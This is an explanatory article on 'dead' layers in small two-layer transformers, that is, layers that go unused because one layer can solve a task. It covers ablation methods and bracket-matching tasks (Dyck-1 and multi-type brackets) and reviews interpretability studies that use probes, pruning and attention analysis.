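# Dead layers in small transformers: when a trained second layer goes unused because one layer solves the task

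## What it means for a trained layer to be dead

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers, and makes a prediction at each position. It processes the sequence in layers, and large language models have dozens of them. Researchers who want to see exactly what a transformer computes often train much smaller ones, with two layers and a single narrow task such as sorting numbers or checking brackets. They sometimes find that the first layer of the trained model solves the task alone. The second layer is then called a dead layer, because deleting it doesn't change the model's accuracy.

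This outcome is slightly odd, because training normally adjusts the weights of both layers at every step, yet here half the network ends up doing nothing useful. Such a model keeps working after the deletion because of how a transformer combines its layers.

### The model as a sum

Each layer has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (a small feed-forward network). The attention sublayer moves information between positions. At each position it computes a query, compares it with the key at every position it can attend to, and takes an average of the values at those positions, weighted toward the best matches. The MLP sublayer then transforms the vector at each position separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream.

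The standard statement of this additive picture comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe the residual stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Their own models had attention sublayers only, but the sum takes in MLPs without trouble. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, write the final stream of a two-layer model as five terms:

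final stream = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

Here e is the embedding, the vector that represents the input token. The a terms are the outputs of the two attention sublayers, and the m terms are the outputs of the two MLPs. The last step, the readout, multiplies the sum by a matrix U to give each possible answer a score, and the model predicts the answer with the highest score. Because multiplication distributes over addition, each term makes its own contribution (Ue, Ua₁ and so on) to the scores.

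The terms depend on one another in only one direction. The second layer computes a₂ and m₂ from the stream after the first layer, but nothing in the first layer depends on the second. Removing the second layer therefore leaves the first three terms unchanged, and the readout receives e + a₁ + m₁. Removing the first layer is more disruptive because the second layer then receives bare embeddings, a kind of input that did not occur in its training. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) makes the same point about large language models, where deleting a late layer should do less damage than deleting an early one because fewer layers take its output as input.

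Researchers knew before transformers existed that residual networks tolerate the deletion of layers. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained an image classifier of 54 blocks, each of which turns its input y into y + f(y). They then deleted one block at a time, so that y passed through unchanged, and did not retrain the network. The error barely changed, apart from a modest effect at the few blocks that shrink the image. In a 15-layer network without the additions, deleting any layer reduced performance to chance, because the only path from input to output ran through it. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletions in a transformer and found that only the first layer was crucial.

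Deleting the layer can still make the model's answer wrong. The sum guarantees that the readout gets a vector it can use, but whether the right answer keeps the top score depends on how much of its lead came from Ua₂ + Um₂.

The five-term sum also leaves out layer normalization. Most transformers rescale the stream before each sublayer and before the readout, so removing one term changes the scale of the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing a single attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention sublayer) from the last layer of a small language model could shorten the stream by around 5%. This is a fairly mild problem when the deleted layer is the last one. Bias terms aside, rescaling the remaining terms by the same factor changes how confident the prediction is but not the ranking of the answers.

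### What ablation is

Deleting a layer is one kind of ablation. In an ablation, the researcher runs the trained model on test inputs, replaces one component's output, runs the rest of the computation with the same weights, and compares the performance with the intact model's. The missing output needs a replacement because a transformer has no null value for it, as *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out. Zero ablation uses zeros, which for a whole layer is the same as skipping it. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over many inputs, and resample ablation uses its output on another input.

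Performance can drop after ablation for two reasons, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. In deletion, the model loses information it was using about the input. In spoofing, the replacement value causes errors in later computation, for instance because it looks like the output for a different input. Only deletion is evidence that the component was doing useful work, and how much of the drop comes from each depends on the replacement value.

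### Dead layers and their lookalikes

A trained layer is dead if removing it leaves the model's performance on the task unchanged and the model still needs the other layer. The second condition excludes models that need neither layer. Whether a layer is dead also depends on the inputs, so a layer that is dead on typical training strings might still matter on strings that almost never appeared in training.

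Four other conditions produce similar evidence. The mildest is a dead attention sublayer, where only the attention part of the layer can be removed. Gatmiry and colleagues test for this in their sorting models. They remove a₂, keep the second MLP, and call the remaining accuracy the model's removability. They call a model's solution two-stage if it depends on the second attention sublayer and single-stage if it doesn't. But they suspect that in single-stage models both MLPs help pick the right number from a few candidates that the first attention sublayer has gathered. If so, the model still uses the second layer's MLP, and the layer as a whole isn't dead.

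A redundant layer is a harder case. Removing it does no harm, but only because the other layer can do the same work. The best-documented example involves attention heads in the language model GPT-2-small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help to write "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three shifts the right name's margin over the wrong one, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Whole layers can also compensate for one another. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) found that when a middle or late layer is skipped in transformers for tabular data, performance dips and then recovers in the layers that follow.

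Gong and colleagues also prove that testing one component at a time, with everything else in place, can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They propose measuring the candidate twice, once with the primary component present and once with it removed. In a two-layer model, this takes four accuracy measurements. The accuracies below are invented, for a task with 20 equally likely answers, so guessing scores 5%.

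| State of the model | Full model | First layer removed | Second layer removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer dead | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Layers redundant | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Second layer a partial backup | 100% | 60% | 100% | 5% |
| Both layers needed | 100% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Neither layer needed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing only the second layer doesn't lower accuracy in four of the five rows, so that test by itself is weak evidence that the layer is dead. Removing the first layer distinguishes a dead second layer from a redundant one, because accuracy would hold up if the second layer could do the task. In the partial-backup row, removing the second layer has no effect on accuracy while the first is present, but lowers it by 55 points once the first is gone. The last column identifies models that need neither layer, which happens when the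 answer depends only on the current token and the embedding and readout can together supply it.

The table can't distinguish a dead second layer from one that copies the first layer's answer and adds it to the residual stream again. Both models score 100, 5, 100 and 5, because the second layer has nothing to copy without the first, and accuracy depends only on which answer ranks highest. Removing a copying layer would shrink the top answer's lead over the runner-up, so it is worth checking the margin or the loss before calling the layer dead.

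A layer may add only a constant. If a₂ + m₂ is the same vector c for every input, the layer carries no information about the input. Zero ablation can still hurt performance because it removes Uc from the scores, and a fixed shift can change which answer scores highest. Mean ablation replaces the layer's output with c, so it changes nothing. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the difference by splitting a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A bias on the readout could replace a layer that adds only a constant, but it is still best to distinguish such a layer from a dead one, since skipping it without adding the bias may break the model.

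Finally, a layer may be useless because it could not be trained. A programming error might have frozen its weights, or bad starting values might have blocked the gradient, the signal training uses to adjust each weight. The four accuracies would look the same as for a dead layer, but we could learn nothing about the task from them. In very deep networks, depth alone can leave a layer with too little gradient to learn from. Veit and colleagues measured gradients that shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks they passed through. This seems unlikely to be the cause with two layers, because the additions give every sublayer a direct route to the readout. Bad starting values are a more plausible cause, and *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026) stresses how closely the proper scale of starting values depends on the residual connections.

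The most convincing check is to retrain the same architecture from another seed, the random number that fixes the initial weights. Sorting models pass this check, since some of the runs by Gatmiry and colleagues use the second attention sublayer and others don't. The architecture therefore did not prevent the other runs from using it.

### Brackets, induction and shortcuts

Two tasks recur in work on small transformers. One is Dyck-1, the language of balanced strings over one pair of brackets. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the set of strings in which no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the whole string has equally many of each. The string `(())` belongs to the language. The string `())(()` does not, even though it has three brackets of each kind, because its third character is an unmatched closing bracket.

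The induction task is to predict the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. In ACABDACDCA, an example from Yang and colleagues, the current token is the final A. C followed the previous A, so the answer is C.

The usual two-layer method for induction is also the clearest example of composition, in which a later layer's queries, keys or values use what an earlier layer wrote. The first layer records at each position which token came just before it, so the C in seventh place is now marked "preceded by A". At the final A, the second layer forms a query for positions with that mark, finds this C (the latest of three matches), and copies it as the prediction. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the mark affects the keys. Composition through queries or keys changes which positions the later attention sublayer attends to, while composition through values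 changes what it copies from them.

A second layer that does not compose with the first is not necessarily dead. Elhage and colleagues observe that in an attention-only model without composition, the second layer's heads behave like extra heads in the first. The model may well perform worse without them.

A single-layer shortcut is a rule that one layer can compute and that gives low loss on the training data, whether or not it is correct on all inputs. Suppose a model is trained to check whether brackets are balanced, and every unbalanced string in the training set has unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rule "accept if the two counts match" then makes no training errors. One layer can compute this rule by spreading its attention evenly over the string and averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. The average is zero exactly when the counts match.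 But the rule also accepts `)(()`, which is unbalanced. If the training set included strings like this, the rule would make errors, and a better rule would lower the loss.

### Three claims that come apart

Saying that "one layer is enough" for a task can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Saying that one layer solves the task can mean that some setting of its weights works. A researcher can show this by writing down the weights, or refute it by proving that no such weights exist. Training results settle the question only in part, because a failed run may have missed a solution that exists. A construction with two layers also doesn't show that both are necessary. For example, Yang and colleagues give a two-layer construction for recognizing Dyck-1 strings, which by itself leaves open whether one layer would be enough.

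It can also mean that a particular trained model uses only one layer. This is a claim about one set of weights, and ablation is the way to test it. It doesn't follow from the existence of a one-layer solution, since a two-layer model can use both layers on a task that needs only one. Whether it holds can also vary from seed to seed.

The remaining claim is that the solution holds on inputs outside the training data, such as longer strings (length generalization) or strings of a rare kind. Ablation on ordinary test inputs doesn't test this. For example, one layer can sort distinct numbers, and the single-stage sorting models of Gatmiry and colleagues have perfect measured accuracy on random inputs of the training length without their second attention sublayer. But they fail on a shuffled run of consecutive integers. This failure is a flaw in the rule these models learned. It doesn't show that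 a single layer can't sort such runs, because other weights in the same layer might succeed.

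## Balanced brackets of one type: counting needs one layer

Counting solves Dyck-1, and a single attention head can count. Researchers use two versions of the task, which require different outputs. In next-bracket prediction, the model reads a string from left to right and lists the symbols that may come next at each position. In recognition, it reads the whole string and then says whether it is balanced. One layer is enough for prediction, but a recognizer must also check every prefix, which a second attention sublayer makes easy.

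### A head that counts

Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, give weights for a one-layer solution. Every key is a vector of zeros, so every comparison between a query and a key gives the same score. The head therefore spreads its attention evenly over the positions up to the current one (a mask hides the later ones). As in the shortcut that compares the two counts, the values are +1 for opening and −1 for closing brackets, so at position t the head outputs the average

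aₜ = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₜ) / t = depth / t

where each o is +1 or −1 and the depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. For the string `(()())` the head's outputs are:

| Position | Bracket | Depth | Head output | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | ( or ) |
| 2 | ( | 2 | 1 | ( or ) |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 1/3 | ( or ) |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 1/2 | ( or ) |
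| 5 | ) | 1 | 1/5 | ( or ) |
| 6 | ) | 0 | 0 | ( or end |

An opening bracket may always come next. A closing bracket may come next if the output is above zero, and the string may end if the output is zero. The output never goes negative on a valid string, so the rest of the model only has to distinguish zero from positive numbers.

The head outputs the depth divided by the position, so its output is 1 at both position 1 and position 2, even though the depth rises from 1 to 2. This doesn't matter for Dyck-1, where only the sign counts, but it matters for languages that limit the depth.

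The division also shrinks the signal at later positions. The smallest positive output at position t is 1/t if t is odd and 2/t if t is even, because depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones. In strings of up to 50 brackets, the smallest positive output is therefore 1/49, or about 0.02. Suppose training places the threshold halfway between that and zero, at 1/98. The model then makes no errors at the training lengths, but at position 99 a depth of one gives 1/99, which is below the threshold, so the model wrongly forbids a closing bracket. The error comes from the threshold, since the count is still correct.

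Numerical precision is not much of an obstacle, since Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that r bits are enough for lengths exponential in r. Layer normalization can amplify a small signal. A start token also helps if the head attends to it along with the brackets. After t brackets, the start token's share of the attention is 1/(t + 1) and the count becomes depth/(t + 1), so both shrink at the same rate. The count minus half the start token's share is therefore positive exactly when the depth is at least one, whatever the length.

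### Why recognition is harder

The string `)(` has one bracket of each kind but isn't balanced. The counting head outputs −1 at position 1, which shows the error, and 0 at position 2. But a recognizer's answer is read from the last position, where the head's output is the same as for `()`.

The two-layer construction that Yang and colleagues present uses the second layer to carry the error forward. The first attention sublayer computes depth/position as before. The first MLP then turns this into an error signal

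Eᵢ = max(0, −depthᵢ / i)

which is positive only where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. The second attention sublayer averages the error signals over the whole string. The string is balanced if that average and the final depth are both zero.

For `())(()`, the first layer's head outputs 1, 0, −1/3, 0, 1/5 and 0. The error signals are 0, 0, 1/3, 0, 0 and 0. The second layer averages them using composition through values, which gives 1/18 at the last position. The final depth is zero, but the average isn't, so the answer is "not balanced".

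The error signal shrinks faster than the count as strings get longer. Yang and colleagues put its smallest nonzero average at 1/n² for a string of length n, compared with 1/n for the count. With fixed weights, their transformer leaves the comparison with zero to a check outside the model. For the model to output a 0 or 1 itself, they have to fix a maximum length in advance so that the threshold can be small enough.

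They state that this construction requires two layers, but that requirement applies only to their construction. More generally, no one-layer model without position information can recognize balanced brackets. `()()` is balanced and `)(()` is not, but both have two brackets of each kind and end in a closing bracket. The model's output at the last position depends only on the last token and on how many tokens of each kind came before it, so it must give both strings the same answer and get one of them wrong.

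Position information removes that obstacle because it lets the head weight the same bracket differently at different positions. A standard argument from communication complexity shows that a size limit remains.

Suppose two people, A and B, each hold some of the brackets and want to compute a one-layer model's output. Each position's score and value depend only on its own bracket and place, so A can add up one share of the attention sum and send it to B, who adds the rest. For H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number, the message takes about H(d + 1)p bits, however long the string is.

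Suppose a string starts with an opening bracket, continues with k blocks of four brackets, and ends with a closing bracket. In each block, A holds the first and third brackets and B holds the second and fourth. Each chooses either "opening, then closing" or "closing, then opening", so every block sums to zero. If both choose "closing, then opening", the block reads `))((` and the depth falls from one to minus one. Any other combination lowers the depth by at most one, so it never goes below zero. The string is therefore balanced unless A and B chose "closing, then opening" in the same block. Checking whether two lists of k choices clash this way takes at least k bits of communication in the worst case. The one-layer model's H(d + 1)p must therefore be at least about k, which grows in proportion to the length of the string. The two-layer construction needs only a few numbers per position,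 with precision that grows like the logarithm of the length.

This limit is weak at the lengths researchers usually test. One head with 16 numbers of 32 bits can use up to 544 bits, so the argument excludes nothing until strings are over 2,000 brackets long. A small one-layer model with position information might recognize Dyck-1 at length 50, although its weights would probably be hard to find. The argument also does not apply to next-bracket prediction, where the correct output at each position depends only on the count.

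Bhattamishra and colleagues describe an external procedure that turns a next-bracket predictor into a recognizer. It runs the predictor along the string, rejects if any bracket was not among the symbols the predictor allowed just before it, and accepts if the predictor allows the string to end after the last bracket. It rejects `)(` at the first bracket, since no balanced string can open with a closing bracket. But the procedure itself does the prefix check, which the second layer did in the recognizer. Success at next-bracket prediction with one layer therefore doesn't show that one layer can recognize Dyck-1 by itself.

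### How far the count gets a recognizer

A recognizer that only checks whether the final count is zero can still score well. Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 brackets, 184,756 have ten opening and ten closing brackets, and only 16,796 of those are balanced. That leaves 1,031,780 invalid strings, of which the recognizer wrongly accepts 167,960, or about 16%.

On a test set that is half valid strings and half random invalid ones, the count classifies every valid string and about 84% of the invalid ones correctly, for an accuracy of about 92%. Accuracy rises to about 95% at length 50 and 96% at length 100, because longer random strings are less likely to have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. If every invalid string had equal numbers, the count would misclassify them all and its accuracy would be 50%.

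A two-layer recognizer could reach 92% accuracy with a dead second layer and still have learned the wrong solution. Random test strings would make the error look small. They would also leave only 8 percentage points for the second layer to add, which may affect whether the model learns to use that layer.

Shortcuts of this sort are a known problem. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tried training small transformers to classify whole strings, generating the invalid examples with a method meant to avoid trivial ones. The models still learned shortcuts on bracket languages with limited depth, so the researchers switched to next-symbol prediction for their main experiments. Bhattamishra and colleagues (2020) had chosen next-symbol prediction for a similar reason: LSTMs (recurrent networks that read one token at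 a time) trained to classify random Dyck-1 strings had failed on adversarial ones, while LSTMs trained on next-symbol prediction had learned the correct mechanism.

A model trained on next-bracket prediction does not need the prefix check, so if it learns to count, we should expect its second layer to go unused.

### What trained models do

There is little direct evidence that the second layer goes unused, because none of the studies in this section deletes the second layer of a two-layer Dyck-1 model and measures the remaining accuracy. They do show that trained models learn to count and that one layer is enough for the task. One study also shows that a program built from the first layer alone can reproduce a deeper model's predictions.

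Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on 10,000 strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on 2,000 strings in each of three length ranges. A string counted as correct only if the model's output was right at every position. The transformers scored 100% on Dyck-1 in all three ranges, up to length 150, both without position encodings and with absolute encodings (one vector per position). With relative encodings, which represent the distance between tokens, accuracy fell to 91% on strings of 52 to 100 brackets. These scores are averages over the five best configurations from a search that included models of different depths, so they alone don't show how many layers the successful models had or used.

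Part of the answer comes from other results in the same paper. Single-layer, single-head transformers generalized well on Shuffle-Dyck, in which each type of bracket must balance but different types may cross. Dyck-1 is the case with one type. In a model trained with two types, attention was almost uniform, and the values for opening and closing brackets had opposite signs and similar sizes. The attention output had a correlation of about 0.99 with depth divided by length. This closely matches the construction and is good evidence that training finds the count, but it doesn't show what an unneeded second layer would do.

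Yang and colleagues cite these experiments when they write that transformers learn to simulate their two-layer algorithm in practice. That claim slightly overstates the results. The models were trained to predict the next symbol, so the experiments support the counting step but not the second layer's averaging of the error signals.

### Extracting a program from the weights

The closest thing to evidence that the second layer goes unused comes from Huang and colleagues, who convert trained transformers into short programs. They write these programs in a version of RASP, a programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. In their version, `select` computes attention scores, `aggregate` takes the weighted average, an element-wise operation represents an MLP, and `project` turns a variable into scores for the possible outputs.

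They first translate the transformer into a program that reproduces its behaviour exactly, provided that a linear operation can replace each layer normalization. The program has a separate variable for each path through the network, so it quickly becomes enormous. A four-layer model with four heads per layer, trained to find the most frequent character in a string, translates into 16,201,616 lines.

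Next, they prune the connections between components by giving each one a gate and training the gates to remove as many connections as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. Where a gate closes, a learned constant replaces the missing signal, a method they adapt from Li and Janson. They also try to split each MLP into simpler single-input functions, refit them, and replace operations with ready-made ones from a library where possible. They count the extraction as a success if the program matches the model's predictions at every position on at least 90% of test strings. For the most-frequent-character model, three lines of the program remained. A one-layer model trained on the same task gave an equivalent program.

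The researchers applied the method to Dyck-1 with limited nesting depth. The models had been trained on strings of up to 50 symbols, and for each depth limit the researchers kept the model that generalized best to longer strings.

| Depth limit | Layers | Heads per layer | Accuracy up to length 50 | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
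| 3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | No |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% | 98.3% | Yes |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 97.4% | Yes, from the first layer only |

The program for depth 4 is the simplest. One head averages evenly over all tokens, including the single start token, and the MLP applies three comparisons to the result. A closing bracket may come next if opening brackets outnumber closing ones, and the string may end if the numbers are equal. An opening bracket may come next if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing ones is less than four times the start token's share. After `((((`, opening brackets make up 4/5 of the average and the start token 1/5, so the two sides are equal and the string has reached the depth limit.

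Bhattamishra and colleagues show that a transformer with neither a start token nor position encodings can't enforce a depth limit of two or more, because a run of opening brackets gives an average of 1 at every position, whatever the depth. In their tests with a limit of two, models without encodings got 7.8% of strings right at the training lengths. Adding encodings raised this to 74.6%, but accuracy on longer strings was only 3.1%. The one-layer models of Huang and colleagues did much better, probably in part because of the start token. Their training also varied the position at which each string began, so that it covered all the position encodings.

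In the model with a depth limit of 2, the head gives different weights to opening and closing brackets, unlike the textbook count, and the rest of the model corrects for the difference. The model still makes no errors up to length 150, which suggests that one layer can solve the task in more than one way.

These three models have only one layer, so they can't show whether training would leave a second one unused, but the four-layer model with a depth limit of 12 can. Its full translation has 389,096 lines by the researchers' formula. After pruning, 14 lines remain, and every attention head and MLP in them comes from the first layer. One head takes the even average. The other attends mainly to the start token but also collects information about the brackets, which helps correct errors in the first head's result. The pruned program agreed with the original model on 92% of strings, and the final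 version, with library operations substituted, agreed on 99%.

When applied to a four-layer model trained to copy a string in reverse, the method kept components from the first, third and fourth layers, so it doesn't always remove later layers. The result for brackets therefore seems to reflect the task, or at least the bracket model's solution to it.

Still, this doesn't show that the model would keep its accuracy if three layers were deleted. Pruning replaces what it removes with learned constants, so the later layers may still add a constant that the model needs. The program also replaces the first layer's MLP with a refitted substitute, which could have taken over work that a later MLP used to do.

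It is harder to rule out that later layers repeat the first layer's count. The token embeddings stay in the residual stream, so a later attention sublayer could compute the same average. Pruning favors short programs and would remove the duplicate, so it would leave a first-layer program whether the later layers were dead or repeating the count.

There is also only one such model. The researchers selected it for its accuracy on long strings, and argue that models that generalize well tend to have simple programs. Other four-layer models trained on the same language may use more of their layers. The paper compares ten seeds per task for algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and copying, but not for brackets.

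### Depth in the first layer, and a case that needs two

Researchers can also recover the count from early layers with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) trained four-layer transformers on 50,000 bracket sequences of length 40, with the current depth (capped at 10) as the label at every position. A probe could read the depth with essentially perfect accuracy from the first layer onwards. The sequences could contain several types of bracket, but depth doesn't depend on type, so counting is enough here too. This result is consistent with the first layer doing the counting, but it doesn't show that the other three layers are dead, because information that a probe can read at one layer may not be in the form the output uses.

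Despite their early access to the depth, Jiang found that the transformers generalized to longer sequences less well than the recurrent networks and state-space models (another family that updates a running state) in the same tests.

A small change to the language makes one layer fail, even with one type of bracket and next-symbol prediction. Bhattamishra and colleagues added a reset symbol, `#`, which cancels everything before it. After `((#` the depth should be zero, but an even average over the string still includes the two opening brackets. To cancel them, the value at `#` would have to depend on what came before it, but in the first layer it depends only on the symbol and perhaps its position. By the second layer, the vector at `#` can already contain the earlier count, so the value at `#` can offset that count.

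The accuracies fit this explanation. Without position encodings, one-layer models got 45.1% of strings right at the training lengths and 38.9% on longer ones, while two-layer models got 100% and 99.2%. With position encodings, the one-layer models' accuracy on longer strings barely changed, at 37.9%.

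## Balanced brackets of several types: the second layer is needed

With two or more types of bracket, a closing bracket must match the type of the most recent unclosed bracket. After `([` the only legal closing bracket is `]`, and after `[(` it is `)`. Both strings contain one bracket of each type, so counting the brackets of each type can't determine which closing bracket is legal.

In this pair, the final bracket is the one to close next, so the last token is enough to determine the answer. Adding `()` to the end of each string removes that clue. `([()` and `[(()` contain the same number of each symbol and both end in `)`, but the first allows `]` next and the second allows `)`. A one-layer model without position information can use only the last token and the counts, so it must give both strings the same answer.

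Position information helps, but a size limit remains, as it did for recognizing Dyck-1. Suppose person A holds the start of a string, made of k pairs of opening brackets, where each pair is either `((` or `[[`. Person B holds the rest. B closes any number of these pairs and fills the remaining places with `()`, so the string always has the same length and the same last bracket. A's share of the attention sum is the same whatever B does, and A can send it in about H(d + 1)p bits. B learns the type of the last open pair from the model's prediction. B can then close that pair and reuse the message to learn the type of the pair before it, repeating this until B knows all k types. The message must therefore contain at least k bits, so a one-layer model has to grow with the depth of nesting.

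This rules out very little in the experiments below, where the training strings nest at most 18 deep. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result for shallow nesting. If a one-layer transformer is to recognize whole balanced strings, its size must grow in proportion to the string's length, even with two bracket types nested at most two deep. The theorem does not cover next-bracket prediction.

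### Matching brackets in two layers

The standard two-layer solution comes from *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021). It predicts the next bracket for any number of bracket types, up to a fixed nesting depth. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) describes it with one attention head per layer.

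The first attention sublayer ignores the types and computes depth/position, exactly like the counting head for Dyck-1. The first MLP then converts this number into a vector that stands for the depth, with the vectors for different depths at right angles to one another. The second attention sublayer uses these vectors as queries and keys. At each position it attends to the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth, and copies that bracket's type. For `(()[()` the steps are:

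| Position | Bracket | First head's output | Depth | Second head attends to | Legal closing bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 1 | ( at 1 | ) |
| 2 | ( | 1 | 2 | ( at 2 | ) |
| 3 | ) | 1/3 | 1 | ( at 1 | ) |
| 4 | [ | 1/2 | 2 | [ at 4 | ] |
| 5 | ( | 3/5 | 3 | ( at 5 | ) |
| 6 | ) | 1/3 | 2 | [ at 4 | ] |

The first head's output is 1/3 at both position 3 and position 6, although the depths are 1 and 2. Dot products between the raw outputs would match the wrong brackets, so the MLP has to combine the output with the position to recover the depth.

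The opening brackets at positions 2 and 4, both before position 6, have depth 2. The later one is always correct, because a second bracket can open at the same depth only after the depth falls below that level, which closes the first.

The two layers compose through the second layer's queries and keys, because the second layer can only match depths that the first layer has added to the residual stream.

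Yao and colleagues encode position i in a string of length n as the single number i/n to favor later brackets. With this encoding, their trained models were almost perfectly accurate on strings much longer than the training strings, while models with learned encodings or the usual sine and cosine encodings generalized poorly.

Trained models often resemble this construction. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) found that the second layer attended to the last unmatched opening bracket or to the start symbol. Friedman and colleagues found the same in models trained on 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The first-layer head in these models attended broadly, though with extra weight on the first token, and gave opening and closing brackets values of opposite sign. Averaged over three seeds, the models were nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets but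 only about 75% accurate on strings nested more deeply than the training data. When they failed, the second-layer head often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low.

### What the model uses

An attention pattern that matches the algorithm suggests but doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, intervened on the pattern. They trained two-layer, one-head models on 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep, and then on four harder languages with up to 40 types nested up to 18 deep. They measured accuracy on closing brackets at least 10 places after their opening partners, and it was 98% or higher.

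In the harder languages, the second-layer head put over 98% of its attention on the last unmatched opening bracket. Attention spread evenly would have put less than 2% there. Masking this one connection lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on average, while masking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Masking the connection to the bracket left accuracy at 4.6% with 20 types, 3.3% with 30, and 2.2% and 2.7% in the two languages with 40. Guessing a type at random would give close to the same scores: 5%, 3.3% and 2.5%.

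Sharma and colleagues also located the step at which information about the bracket's type reaches the prediction position. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model got the matching closing bracket wrong. Then, one stage at a time, they restored the residual stream at the prediction position to its value for the original string. Restoring it just before the second attention sublayer had almost no effect. Restoring it just after that sublayer always recovered the right answer, as it must, because every later step acts on that position alone.

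Both tests show that these models get the bracket type through the second attention sublayer. They don't quite rule out a weaker fallback in the first layer, because in both the second head keeps running and may overwrite a correct type with a wrong one. Removing the second attention sublayer would test for this fallback directly.

The researchers then looked at information that a probe could read. A linear probe on the final stream predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 on ordinary test strings. A second probe predicted the distance between two brackets in the tree of nested pairs, with a correlation of 0.35. Removing the depth direction from the stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder languages. The results for distance, in the original language, depended on how many directions the researchers removed:

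| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 points | 20 points |
| 8 | 1.5 points | 49 points |
| 16 | 32 points | 63 points |
| 32 | 46 points | 75 points |

With 16 or more directions, the results varied widely, but with 2 or 8, the distance directions were clearly less important than random ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a model can contain readable information that its predictions don't depend on.

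The models may still use depth. The probes read the stream after the second layer, and the removal seems to take place there too, after the second attention sublayer has already attended to its bracket. When the researchers instead removed the probes' directions from the second layer's queries and keys, attention to the correct bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. They report no comparison with random directions for this test, so some of the drop may be general damage, but a drop is what we would expect if the models use the two-layer algorithm.

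Bracket depth matters more directly when it determines the output. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* studied languages that a machine with counters can recognize, a class that includes Dyck-1. Removing the direction a probe had found for depth reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

One of the extra seeds in the bracket experiments is an exception. It reached comparable accuracy, but its specialized attention was in the first layer. Sharma and colleagues don't explain this or report whether the model still needed its second layer. A dead second layer is possible here, since the size argument above doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at depth 10.

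The results were similar when they trained the same architecture to match a verb to its subject. In three of four seeds, masking the second layer's connection from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, part of the information passed through the first layer, and accuracy collapsed only when they masked the connection in both layers.

### Attention maps without structure

Many accurate models lack an easily interpreted head that puts 98% of its attention on the right bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* by training two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types nested up to four deep. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention maps, the grids of weights from each position to every earlier one, typically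 did not pick out the last unmatched opening bracket.

The maps also differed greatly between seeds. Across 40 initializations, the squared differences between two models' maps for the same string added up to 2.20 on average with position encodings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for pairs of randomly generated maps.

The second layer can match brackets without a head that focuses on one position, because the contributions of closed pairs can cancel. Suppose the first layer marks each bracket in `([()` with its type and level. In the second layer, let each opening bracket's value be a vector for its type and level, and let its closing partner's value be the negative of that vector. If the head attends evenly to all positions, the final `()` cancels, leaving a sum that represents "`(` at level 1" and "`[` at level 2". The current depth is 2, so the second MLP can select the level-2 entry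 and predict `]`. For `[(()`, the types at the two levels are swapped, and the same procedure gives `)`.

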